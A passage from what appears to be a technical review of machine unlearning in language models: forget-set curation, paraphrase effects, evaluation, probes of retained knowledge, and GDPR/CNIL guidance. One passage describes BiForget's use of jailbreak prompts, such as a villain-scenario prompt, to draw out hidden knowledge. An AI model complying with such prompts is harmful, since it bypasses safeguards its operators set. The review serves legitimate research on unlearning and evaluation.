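A passage with 15 random words in it makes little sense, but it added more to the model's memory of the original than any paraphrase did. Paraphrases also added more when they shared more wording with the original. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared an average of 29 four-token sequences with it, while Llama's shared about 8. The researchers conclude that memorization depends mainly on shared tokens and that shared meaning plays a limited role.

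They measured learning rather than unlearning, but if paraphrases add little to a model's memory of exact text, unlearning paraphrases may also do little to remove it. This would help explain why paraphrased forget sets seemed to reduce privacy leakage less than the original text did.

Mosaic memory also makes a forget set harder to complete. In SlimPajama, a large training dataset, passages with about 1,000 exact copies also had roughly 4,000 near-copies that differed by up to 14 edits. Shilov and colleagues argue that unlearning will have to deal with groups of related texts, because removing one version may leave the knowledge in place.

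### Larger models may depend less on wording

The mosaic memory experiments used models with at most about three billion parameters, and Shilov and colleagues note that meaning might matter more in larger ones. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found evidence that it does. They translated 1,000 web documents or altered their surface form in other ways, then compared the gradients of the original and altered versions.

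They measured similarity with the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

$$\cos(g, g') = \frac{\langle g, g'\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}$$

In weaker models, the gradients of an English document and its translation could be no more similar than those of two unrelated English documents. Language and capitalization affected gradient similarity more than content did. Documents with the same meaning had more similar gradients in more capable models, and their gradients also grew more similar as a single model trained.

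The result applies directly to gradient ascent, which follows the same gradients in the opposite direction. Under the first-order approximation used earlier for omitted facts, a step on a paraphrase raises the loss on the original by η⟨g, g′⟩, while a step on the original raises it by η‖g‖². If the two gradients are equally long, the ratio of these increases is the cosine between the gradients. With a cosine of 0.3, a step on the paraphrase raises the original's loss 30% as much as a step on the original would. With a cosine of 0.9, it raises the loss 90% as much, so the wording hardly matters.

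This suggests that paraphrased forget sets could work better on more capable models. But Kazdan and colleagues studied ordinary documents, not memorized ones, and they didn't test unlearning. Most of the unlearning experiments described so far used models with seven or eight billion parameters, so their results may overstate how much wording matters in the largest current models.

### It depends on what the model should forget

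Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the targets are separated:

| Target | What unlearning seems to follow | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A whole subject, such as hazardous biology | The subject's vocabulary | Paraphrases and bare lists of terms worked about as well as full articles |
| A single fact, such as a name | Partly the fact and partly its phrasing | Forgetting spread to new phrasings but weakened with new answer formats, and the name often survived when its template didn't |
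| An exact text | Sequences of tokens | Near-copies added more to memorization than paraphrases did |

When the target is a whole subject, a paraphrase can change every sentence and still keep the subject's vocabulary, so Wang and colleagues' results could occur without the method recognizing meaning. A single fact leaves the method less shared vocabulary to work with, because the fact's name or date may appear in only a few examples, and much of the update may go to the phrasing around it. When the target is an exact text, the model has to forget the wording itself, and a paraphrase removes most of that wording.

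The methods also differ in how much they depend on wording. GA and NPO lower the probability of particular tokens, which explains why they struggle when the answer is a letter or when many examples share a template. Refusal training depends even more on the format of the question. RMU acts on internal representations, but its sensitivity to keywords and its weaker results across languages suggest that it still depends on wording.

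The studies also tested different things. Wang and colleagues changed the forget set, Ye and colleagues changed the questions, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* trained the models again. A model could pass the first test and fail the other two.

The individual results are fairly secure for the models tested, especially the findings that forgetting is weaker on multiple-choice questions about people and that names survive when templates are suppressed. The pattern in the table is inferred from separate studies. Nobody has yet compared all three targets using the same models and methods, so differences in training could explain part of the pattern.

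To compare the two explanations directly, researchers could reword the forget set by controlled amounts and repeat the test on models of different sizes. Skow and colleagues have already produced 52,916 paraphrases of TOFU's questions and sorted them into types, from changes of tense to rewordings whose shared meaning a reader must infer. If unlearning with each type removed the original fact equally well, Wang and colleagues' claim about meaning would have much stronger support. Wording would be the better explanation if removal weakened as the paraphrases shared fewer words with the original.

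## Can a good forget set be built from a removal request?

People who want something removed from a model usually give the developer a title, a name or a topic. They may ask for the model to stop reproducing a song, or for the removal of information about themselves or knowledge of biological weapons. The developer must then produce training examples for the unlearning method, a step that Jha and colleagues call forget-set curation. The developer can search a large collection of text for matching material or generate some with a language model. Both approaches have worked in some tests, but the results depend heavily on the unlearning method and its settings.

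### A benchmark that starts from the request

Jha and colleagues built the CleanSlate benchmark to test the whole process, from the request to the changed model. It covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg. Each request lists 50 works that the model should stop reproducing.

To test for reproduction, the benchmark moves through each work 10 characters at a time. At each position, it gives the model 100 characters of the text, x, and calculates the probability that the model continues with exactly the next 100 characters, z:

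$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{|z|} p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

A passage counts as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001, so sampling 1,000 continuations would produce at least one exact copy on average. If 100 characters make up about 25 tokens, a passage reaches the threshold when the model gives each correct token a typical probability of 0.001^(1/25), or about 0.76.

A work qualifies for a removal request only if at least 5% of its passages are extractable from the model, so each model has its own list of qualifying works. Most passages in these works are still not extractable. For Llama-3.1-8B, 599 of the 8,513 passages in the requested works were extractable.

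The model should still know what the works are about, so CleanSlate includes 12,088 factual questions, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. It also checks whether the model can still reproduce passages from works nobody asked to remove, and runs six tests of general ability in areas such as maths, reasoning and programming.

### How far a song spreads

Jha and colleagues measured how much of each work appears word for word in several large text collections. One of these, used to train the OLMo 3 models, contains the 147 or more documents mentioned earlier that include fragments of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Matches of at least five words covered 94.2% of the song, and those of at least 25 words covered 56.4%.

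The five-word figure probably overstates the song's presence, because many five-word phrases are ordinary English. The 25-word figure is better evidence of copying. Exact matching also misses text, since a changed comma or capital letter breaks the match.

The lyrics of new songs spread quickly. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained some 50-word stretches of it at least 10,000 times. Lyrics can also be older than the song they appear in. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, and about 20% of the song is covered by seven-word matches to a collection that predates it. A forget set built by searching for the song's lyrics could therefore include the poem, even though nobody asked to remove it.

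### Completing text that isn't in the training data

Finding every exact copy might still not be enough. Jha and colleagues cite *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), which found that models can complete a text word for word even after researchers removed its exact matches from the training data. Near-copies are one likely reason, since the work on mosaic memory showed that a model can memorize a passage from several slightly different versions of it.

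Repetition is another reason. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-32B are older than The Weeknd's 2025 song "Drive", but gave high probabilities to parts of its chorus. In those passages, the 100 characters given to the model are nearly identical to the 100 it has to produce, so it can repeat the pattern.

Extractability therefore doesn't prove that a model was trained on a work. Retraining without the listed documents, the usual standard for perfect unlearning, might also not stop a model from reproducing a song. A developer who wants to prevent that output may need to include the song's text in the forget set, even if that exact text wasn't in the training data.

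### Search results compared with the test passages

Jha and colleagues built forget sets in four ways. Two used BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. One searched part of a pretraining collection, and the other searched a smaller collection from a later stage of training. The third looked for the longest exact matches in the smaller collection. The fourth used every test passage from the requested works. They included it as a stress test, since a developer who trains on the test passages can't use them as an independent check.

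They first ran all four with SimNPO, the variant of negative preference optimization (NPO) that doesn't need a reference model. For a continuation z, let ℓ̄ be the average negative log-probability of its tokens. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SimNPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\beta(\bar\ell - \delta)\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Jha and colleagues set β to 2 and δ to 0. With these settings, the push on a passage fades as the passage becomes less likely. A passage whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.37 gets about a quarter of the push that a perfectly memorized one gets.

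The table shows average results for six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The first two columns give the net fall in the number of extractable passages, and the last two give changes in percentage points.

| Forget set | Requested works | Other works | Factual questions | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
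| Exact matches, later training text | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

SimNPO suppressed other works slightly more than the requested ones when it used the search-built sets, and suppressed nearly everything when it used the test passages. The side effects look larger in passage counts than in percentages, because the other works contain far more extractable passages. On Llama-3.1-8B, the first forget set removed about 170 passages from the requested works and about 5,700 from the rest.

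Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. The three search-built sets suppressed 39% to 48% of the requested passages in the two largest models, but less than 3% in OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. OLMo-3-32B was the only model in which SimNPO suppressed the requested works clearly more than the others, by 43% to 45% compared with 31% to 36%.

The fourth forget set had the advantage of size as well as content. Every SimNPO run made one pass through its forget set, so a larger set meant more training. For OLMo-3-32B, the test passages supplied 67,323 examples and the first BM25 search supplied 2,737. Jha and colleagues treat size as part of what a curator produces. That is reasonable for comparing complete systems, but the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better text.

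### The same forget set with another unlearning method

Jha and colleagues then reused the forget sets with two other methods, representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) and UNDIAL, on the three smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B). UNDIAL takes a frozen copy of the original model, subtracts 10 from its score for each correct token, and trains the model to match the resulting predictions.

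| Forget set | Method | Requested works | Other works | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining text | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| BM25, pretraining text | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| BM25, pretraining text | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| The test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| The test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| The test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

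The search-built set looked almost useless with SimNPO, but with UNDIAL it worked nearly as well as the test passages. It must have contained enough relevant text, so the search alone doesn't explain its poor result with SimNPO.

Training settings may explain some of the difference. The researchers ran UNDIAL for two passes through the forget set and SimNPO for one. They also gave UNDIAL's forget loss eight times as much weight relative to its retain loss. SimNPO might have suppressed more with stronger settings.

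The average for RMU describes none of the three models well. With the BM25 set, RMU suppressed 97% of the requested passages in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered the model's general ability by 38.5 points. It had almost no effect on the requested passages in the other two models.

### Why no combination was selective

Whenever a method strongly suppressed the requested works, it also suppressed most of the others. Jha and colleagues suggest this happens because works share text. Songs in particular share idioms, stock phrases and lines from choruses. When SimNPO trained on the test passages, it suppressed 99.5% of the extractable passages in other songs but only 66.9% of those in other books. The figure for books is less reliable, because a request usually contained only one or two books.

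The threshold may exaggerate the damage. If the typical probability of a correct token falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the probability of a 25-token continuation falls from 0.0038 to 0.00075, and the passage stops being extractable. A similar drop across all lyrics could therefore remove thousands of passages from the count, though the model still predicts most of each one correctly. The threshold may also exaggerate how well the requested works were removed, because a continuation with a probability of 0.00075 would still appear about once in 1,300 attempts.

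The retain set may also be partly responsible. In every run, it consisted of 1,646 excerpts from Wikipedia articles, so no training example directly protected the model's memory of other songs. Adding other lyrics might make unlearning more selective, but the researchers didn't test this. If those lyrics contained lines from the requested song, the retain loss would also protect the lines that were supposed to be removed.

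How much the lack of selectivity matters depends on the developer. A company that doesn't want its chatbot to recite any song might not mind losing the other lyrics, but losing public-domain books or general ability would be a real drawback. With the search-built sets, SimNPO and UNDIAL lowered accuracy on the factual questions by less than three points on average, but RMU lowered it by as much as 11.3 points. Training Qwen3-8B on the test passages with SimNPO lowered its accuracy on these questions by 21.9 points, from 34.7% to 12.8%, so the model lost much of its factual knowledge about the works as well as their wording.

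### Asking a model what it knows about a person

For personal information, the developer needs to know which facts the model has learned, and the training data may not be available to search. Kim and colleagues propose getting the list from the model itself with a method called CONFS (Confession-to-Forget-Set):

1. The developer gives the model only the person's name, asks it to recall everything it remembers, and repeats the request five times.
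2. GPT-4o breaks the answers into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value.
3. If a value could have details of its own, the developer asks the model for one. For example, if the model names a book by the person, the next question might be when it came out. The model can answer "unknown".
4. GPT-4o turns each fact into one or two questions with answers.
5. The model answers each question five more times, and a smaller language model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the recorded one. CONFS keeps the fact if the average is below 0.7.

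The last step is meant to remove facts that the model made up on the spot, but it is fairly lenient. If three of the five answers clearly contradicted the recorded answer and two agreed with it, the average would be about 0.6 and the fact would stay.

An invented fact can also pass the check if the model repeats it consistently. Kim and colleagues keep such facts on purpose, because the model would still give users this false information. That makes sense for someone who wants the model to stop making claims about them, true or false, but the finished list is then not reliable evidence of what was in the training data.

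The researchers tested CONFS on 20 of TOFU's invented authors, for whom the benchmark supplies a correct list of 400 question-answer pairs. They compared it with asking a model directly for question-answer pairs and with RWKU's procedure, in which the original model writes about the person. In the table, recall is the share of TOFU's facts that each forget set recovered, and precision is the share of the forget set that matched one of those facts. The last two columns give the probability of correct answers after unlearning with NPO, which was 0.99 in both cases before unlearning.

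| Forget set | Pairs | Recall | Precision | Target facts | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU's own list | 400 | – | – | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Free recall | 392 | 18% | 9% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| RWKU's procedure | 4,000 | 16% | 26% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| CONFS without the consistency check | 757 | 38% | 23% | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| CONFS | 300 | 38% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Unlearning with CONFS removed more of the target knowledge and preserved more of the rest than unlearning with free recall or RWKU's procedure. The RWKU set was ten times as large as TOFU's own list but recovered only 16% of it, partly because many of its questions called for opinions or summaries, such as a description of an author's writing style. The consistency check removed 457 pairs without lowering recall. With NPO, it also left the target facts more probable than before, so the check protected other knowledge but weakened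 forgetting.

The 38% recall understates how many facts CONFS captured, because the scoring is strict. TOFU often combines several facts in one answer, such as a full name and a birthplace, while CONFS puts each in a separate pair and gets no credit unless one pair covers the whole answer. For more than half of the missed answers, the CONFS set contained at least one of the component facts. It probably still left out many facts, and these would probably stay in the model, since forgetting barely spreads from one personal fact to another.

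The benefits were much smaller for real people. For the first ten people in RWKU, the score for direct questions after gradient ascent was 0.060 with CONFS and 0.065 with RWKU's procedure. With NPO, CONFS made no difference. It helped more with refusal training, lowering the score from 0.525 to 0.368.

The fictional writers in TOFU have distinctive names, and the people in RWKU are famous. CONFS might work less well for a private person with a common name, because the model could mix up several people. Using GPT-4o also means sending the recovered facts to an outside company. The developer can avoid this by using a smaller open model such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which produced forget sets of almost the same quality.

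### Writing a textbook about the topic

If the request is to remove a whole subject, there may be no list of facts to recover. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* describes a method that needs only the subject's name. GPT-4o-mini divides the subject into 10 areas. For each area, it writes 20 points for each of four kinds of reader, from primary school pupils to PhD students. It then writes five short textbook chapters for each of the 800 points. The method splits the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest sentences as the forget set.

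The variety seems to help. When the researchers removed the division into points, the average score for unlearning biology, which combines forgetting with general ability (higher is better), fell from 17.8 to 13.5. When they removed all the intermediate steps, the score also fell for Harry Potter but hardly changed for cybersecurity.

A textbook can work better than the original text for removing knowledge. With RMU on Llama 3, training on excerpts from the Harry Potter novels lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the books from 75.6% to 36.8%, but also lowered accuracy on maths problems from 75.3% to 20.6%. Training on the textbook lowered accuracy on the Harry Potter questions to 26.2% and left maths accuracy at 73.3%. The researchers didn't test whether the model could still recite the novels. A textbook would probably be a poor choice for preventing that, since it contains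 little of the novels' exact wording.

Text collected by people isn't always better either. The researchers also tested CTFTime, a cybersecurity forget set that an earlier team had scraped from relevant sources and filtered by length or keywords. Unlearning it with RMU lowered Mistral's accuracy on maths problems from 50.2% to 4.5%, while the textbook set lowered it only to 48.7%. Both sets brought accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions close to chance.

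The reported results are somewhat optimistic. For each forget set, the researchers tried many training settings, picked the three best based partly on WMDP or Harry Potter scores, and averaged their results. A developer removing a new subject may have no such test for choosing settings.

### Using the model's own text

GPT-4o-mini's textbook may include facts that the target model never learned. BiForget, the method in *From Domains to Instances*, instead uses the target model itself to generate the forget set. RWKU took a similar approach earlier, but BiForget adds several ways to draw out knowledge that ordinary questions might miss.

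The model first lists important people, objects or ideas in the subject, then writes short texts about each. BiForget turns the n texts so far into vectors h that represent their meaning, and measures how different they are on average:

$$Dist = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(h_i, h_j)\right)$$

It stops this stage when a new batch changes the average by less than 0.001. It then uses jailbreak prompts to generate 1,000 more texts. Finally, it prompts the model for 1,000 question-answer pairs and keeps those whose least likely tokens still have a fairly high probability, which suggests that the model has memorized them.

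On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, BiForget's forget set was half the size of the original text. Unlearning with NPO and a retain loss reduced both kinds of memorization by similar amounts with either set, but BiForget's set preserved more utility (20.8 against 14.5). Both scores were still far below the 74.5 of a model retrained without the books.

BiForget's effectiveness depends on how well the model knows the subject. It did better than WMDP's own papers at removing biology knowledge from Llama 3 with all three unlearning methods tested, but worse at removing cybersecurity knowledge. The researchers attribute the worse result to the model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, which limits what it can write.

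The jailbreak prompts can also lead the model to invent material. One prompt describes a villain, Dr. Al, who has captured the hero and is explaining his evil plan, and instructs the model to output whatever it has learned. In a published sample from the Harry Potter forget set, Harry negotiates a contract with Dr. Al, which never happens in the novels. BiForget filters out off-topic texts but doesn't check whether the remaining ones are true. Invented material may do little harm when the target is a whole subject, because bare lists of technical terms can be enough to suppress one. It would be a bigger problem for a request about a person, since unlearning facts that a model never learned can damage its other knowledge.

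### Is a model's own text really better?

*From Domains to Instances* gives a mathematical argument for using the target model's own text. Let g(q) be the average gradient on generated text with distribution q, and g_f the gradient on the ideal forget data, which has distribution p_f. Under certain assumptions, the error in the gradient is limited by

$$\lVert g(q) - g_f \rVert \le L\, W_1(q, p_f)$$

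where W₁ measures the distance between the two distributions and L is a constant. The argument is that a model's own text should be closer to its training data than another model's text, and should therefore give a more accurate gradient.

A smaller upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error. If the bounds are 2 for the model's own text and 3 for another model's text, the actual errors could still be 1.5 and 1. The paper also assumes without proof that the model's own text is closer.

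The experiments are inconclusive too. For Harry Potter, the target model's text was closer to the subject (a distance of 14.9) than text from two other models (18.0 and 19.7). That lead is small, given that the distance for the target model's text varied by about 2.8 between random seeds. The comparison also measured only the texts' relevance, not how well they worked for unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* did compare unlearning results. Textbooks written by Mistral worked at least as well on Mistral as those from GPT-4o-mini, but Llama 3 did worse with its own biology textbook.

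The two papers also report conflicting results for the textbook method. Both tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RMU and with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), another unlearning method. The table shows forget accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

| Method and forget set | *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* | *From Domains to Instances* |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.0% | 71.1% |
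| RMU, WMDP's papers | 27.8% | 28.4% |
| RMU, textbook | 49.2% | 33.0% |
| RMU, BiForget | – | 26.5% |
| ELM, WMDP's papers | 56.7% | 32.2% |
| ELM, textbook | 45.0% | 60.2% |
| ELM, BiForget | – | 29.3% |

With ELM, the textbook beat WMDP's papers by almost 12 points in the first study but lost to them by 28 points in the second, even though the second study took its ranges of settings from the first. Differences in how the researchers chose among those settings may explain the reversal. Until the cause is known, a developer should test each candidate forget set with the method it intends to use rather than rely on one published comparison.

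### Unlearning without keeping the forget set

Forget sets also create a privacy problem, because a company must keep the unwanted data until it finishes unlearning. Companies often process deletion requests in batches, so sensitive records may stay in storage for months. Newatia and colleagues designed RELOAD, a method that lets a company delete the records immediately.

This is the method described earlier for correcting models trained on corrupted data. Apart from the model and the retain set, it needs only the gradient for the whole training set, D, saved at the end of training. Subtracting the gradient for the retained data leaves the gradient for the deleted data, because the total loss is the sum of the losses on individual examples:

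$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(D_f) = \nabla\mathcal{L}(D) - \nabla\mathcal{L}(D_r)$$

RELOAD takes one gradient ascent step in this direction. It can't take a second in the same way, because the saved gradient applies only to the original weights. Instead, it looks for weights that are closely tied to the deleted data by calculating a "knowledge value" for each weight k:

$$KV_k = \frac{|\nabla_k\mathcal{L}(D) - \nabla_k\mathcal{L}(D_r)| + \epsilon}{|\nabla_k\mathcal{L}(D)| + \epsilon}$$

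The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Newatia and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that training has fitted the weight closely to the deleted data. RELOAD reinitializes the weights with the lowest values, then trains the model on retained data to repair the damage.

In an image classification test, the researchers removed a random 10% of the training data. RELOAD's accuracy on the removed images was within 0.3 points of a retrained model's. The other methods in their main comparison, several of which had access to the forget set, were at least 13 points away.

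The results for language models are more limited. RELOAD removed 1% of TOFU's fictional authors with a forget quality of 0.40, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. It took eight minutes on Llama-2-7B and changed 7% of the weights. When the researchers removed 5% or 10% of the authors, the model forgot them but never regained its utility. They suggest this was because they had little retained data for repairs, at most 195 examples.

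The saved gradient has one number for every weight, so it can take up as much storage as the model itself. A developer also has to save it during the original training, which rules out the method for most existing models.

With RELOAD, the company no longer has to store the forget set, but it still has to know which records to delete before it can calculate the gradient for the rest. If it misses a copy of a song, that copy stays in the retain set, and the repair step may train the model on it again.

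## How can removal be checked when the forget set is doubtful?

Developers often check unlearning with questions about the forget set. This can't reveal what the set missed, because the test has the same gaps. If a model knows ten facts about someone, but the forget set contains only five and unlearning removes only those, the test will show complete removal no matter how many questions it asks about them.

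Such a test also overstates success when the list includes facts the model never learned. The model fails questions about those facts after unlearning, but it would have failed them before too. The developer should therefore ask the original model every question first and drop the ones it can't answer.

### A test plan

Each check in this plan looks for the effect of one possible flaw.

| Possible flaw in the forget set | Check | Comparison |
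|---|---|---|
| It omits facts | Ask about known facts deliberately left out of the set | Facts about other people |
| It uses one phrasing, format or language | Ask in other wordings, formats, languages and scripts | The original model |
| It contains a paraphrase or fragments of a text | Give the model the opening of the real text and measure the probability of the real continuation | Similar texts the model never saw |
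| It leaves traces of the training text | Run a membership inference attack | A model that never saw the text |
| It is too small or repetitive for lasting removal | Fine-tune on harmless data, then repeat the other checks | Scores before fine-tuning |
| It includes irrelevant or never-learned material | Ask about neighbouring facts and read some long answers | The original model |

A developer doesn't know which facts the forget set is missing, but it can imitate the problem by leaving some listed facts out of a trial run. If the model can still produce those facts afterwards, it can probably also produce the ones nobody listed. The developer then goes back to the original model and runs unlearning on the full list. The trial measures how far forgetting spreads beyond the facts the method is given, but it doesn't test the final model.

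A membership inference attack needs many texts to give a reliable result, so it works better for a publisher's archive than for one person's biography. Removal also counts as a failure if the result shows over-unlearning.

Fine-tuning can change which method looks best. Singh and colleagues had models unlearn their 100 questions about historical events, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated data. Forget accuracy rose from 2% to 51% for gradient difference, but only from 12% to 14% for representation misdirection unlearning (RMU). They also cite evidence that knowledge can come back when a model's weights are stored at lower precision, which is commonly done to save memory. Developers should therefore test the exact version they plan to release.

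The last check needs written answers because multiple-choice tests can miss serious damage. After unlearning with gradient difference, the model's MMLU accuracy was 57.5%, only about two points below the original's. But its written answers often repeated a single token, and when a language model compared them with the original's, the unlearned model had a win rate of 0.22, where 0.5 would mean equal quality.

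### Worst-case evaluation

Singh and colleagues count a fact as known if any of several prompts brings it out. For a forget set with N questions, the worst-case forget accuracy is

$$J_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{p\in P_i}\text{correct}(p)$$

where P_i is the set of prompts for question i, and correct(p) is 1 if the model answers prompt p correctly and 0 otherwise.

Language models wrote 15 paraphrases of each historical question and nine of each question from RWKU, the benchmark of famous people. The researchers also asked each paraphrase after three unrelated questions with their answers, which makes the model more likely to keep answering. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer was correct, and it agreed with human judgements much better than ROUGE-L did. ROUGE-L can give a high score to a sentence with the wrong date.

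| Questions | Rise for the original model | Rise after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Historical events | 31 points | Up to 43 points |
| Famous people (RWKU) | 17 points | 6 to 28 points |

Before unlearning, the original model's worst-case accuracy on the historical questions was 76%, compared with about 45% on the standard test. The standard test therefore missed roughly two fifths of what prompting could elicit from the model. This means some of the rise after unlearning is not due to failed removal, and the fairest comparison is with the original model on the same prompts.

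More attempts also give a model more chances to guess. If each guess is right with probability g and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts is

$$1 - (1-g)^n$$

A model that guesses at random among four options has a 92% chance of being right at least once in nine attempts, so worst-case scoring is almost useless for multiple-choice questions. With a 1% chance of guessing a name or date, the chance of at least one correct guess in 15 attempts is still 14%. Singh and colleagues reduced the problem by asking only for specific dates, names and places. A developer can measure how often lucky guesses still occur by using the same number of prompts for facts the model never learned.

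On RWKU's direct questions, worst-case accuracy was 78.6% for the original model and 50.4% after negative preference optimization (NPO). JensUn, a method from Singh and colleagues, lowered it to 6.1% when removing knowledge of ten people at once, but only to 16.9% for 20 people with the same settings. A method that passes with one request may therefore do worse with a batch.

### Knowledge that remains inside the model

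A model can fail every question and still store the answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how this could happen at the last step of producing a token. The model multiplies its final hidden vector R by a matrix W and adds a constant b to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$V = WR + b$$

Suppose the hidden vector stores a fact along some direction v, and moving the vector in that direction adds five to every token's score. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they don't change, and the fact has no effect on the answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues proved that the information visible in the output is at most

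$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

S is the sensitive fact, Z the next token and C the preceding text. The variance measures how much the vector's average position along v depends on the fact, and ε measures how unevenly a move along v changes the scores. If ε is zero, the output contains no information about the fact. The amount of information about the fact in the hidden vector has a separate lower bound that doesn't depend on W, so it can stay large. The proof relies on assumptions about random variation in the vector, and it shows only that this kind of hiding is possible.

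To find out whether it happens in practice, they trained probes on models unlearned with several methods:

1. They ran questions from the forget set through an unlearned model and recorded the hidden vectors at one layer.
2. They trained a new output matrix to produce the correct answers from those vectors, using 80% of the questions.
3. They tested it on the other 20% and repeated the process for other layers.

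Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, probes recovered information that most of the unlearned models didn't show in their normal answers. In one case, a model unlearned with NPO was asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. It answered 2004, but a probe near the end of the network gave the correct year, 2005. RMU did better than NPO on WMDP's multiple-choice questions but worse when a probe generated full answers.

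These results are tentative, partly because the MUSE news test had only 100 questions. That leaves 20 for testing the probe, so each question is worth five percentage points. A probe could also infer some answers from what it learned about the same subject in training. The best control is an identical probe on a model that never saw the forget set, but Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original model.

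Sampling 64 answers to each question raised NPO's score on the news questions from 41.3 in the standard test to 90.9, close to the original model's 96.4. Some of that increase comes from lucky guesses, as in worst-case evaluation.

The paper's own method, PARS, trains the model to defeat the probes while the probes are also being trained. Fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set raised verbatim memorization to 26.8 with PARS and 41.3 with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist relearning. The PARS figure is 35% lower, although the paper's text claims a 61% reduction. PARS also had a membership score of −104.6 on TOFU, while the original model and the other methods scored between −1.8 and −6.3. The paper treats lower scores as better, but one this extreme may be a sign of over-unlearning.

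Probes require access to a model's internal states, so they matter most when a developer releases the weights. They also use questions from the forget set, so they can't find facts missing from that set.

### Example: a request that lists five facts out of ten

Suppose Maria Keller asks a developer to remove her personal data from a model. She lists her date of birth, home town, employer, job title and school. The model can also reproduce her phone number, street, husband's name, former employer and a past illness. The results below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the experiments above.

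| Check | Result | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the list | The model answers none of the five | The listed facts seem to be gone |
| Trial runs, each leaving out one listed fact | The model still knows the missing fact in four of five runs | Forgetting doesn't spread, so unlisted facts probably remain |
| Rewordings, formats and languages | A multiple-choice question brings out her employer | Removal of one listed fact depended on the question |
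| Opening of her online biography | The model continues with her former employer | The list was incomplete |
| Membership inference | The result is unclear | One biography is too little text for a reliable test |
| Fine-tuning on cooking recipes | Her date of birth returns | The model had hidden this fact, not lost it |
| Probe on the internal states | It recovers her employer and date of birth | The two facts are still stored |
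| Questions about her colleagues | The model answers 19 of 20 correctly, as before | Unlearning did little damage nearby |

Seven of the ten facts remain available: the five omitted from the forget set, her employer and her date of birth. The first test nevertheless suggests that all five facts in the forget set are gone.

To find more of the missing facts, the developer can ask the original model open questions about her. If two searches are independent, their overlap gives a rough estimate of the total number of facts, a method ecologists use to count animals:

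$$\text{total} \approx \frac{\text{facts on list 1} \times \text{facts on list 2}}{\text{facts on both lists}}$$

If the model produces six true facts and three of them are among the five on Keller's list, the estimated total is 5 × 6 / 3, or ten. The two lists together contain eight facts, so about two are missing from both. The estimate will usually be too low, because the facts most likely to appear on one list are also the most likely to appear on the other. A developer can still use it as a sign that Keller's list is incomplete.

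### What the law asks

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have an organization erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when it processed the data unlawfully. Whether this right extends to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, addressed that question in December 2024.

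The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely to reveal personal data about anyone in its training data, whether through direct extraction or queries, by any means someone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion also treats a successful test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Authorities may expect stronger testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

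The GDPR doesn't require people to identify the training text that contains their data, but in practice they may have to help. In January 2026, the French data protection authority, CNIL, published *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*. Under this guidance, a developer that can show it can't identify someone's data may tell them so, but should let them provide more information where possible. It can ask for the addresses of web pages or for prompts that reveal the memorized data. CNIL also recommends that developers of generative models have their own procedure for querying a model about the person.

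CNIL accepts that developers generally can't yet find everything a model has memorized about someone without such help. But the person's prompts may have the same gaps as their list. If Keller asks for all her data to be erased, the five facts she didn't mention are still part of her request. CNIL recommends that developers tell people how they interpreted the request and whether they were unable to rule out memorization.

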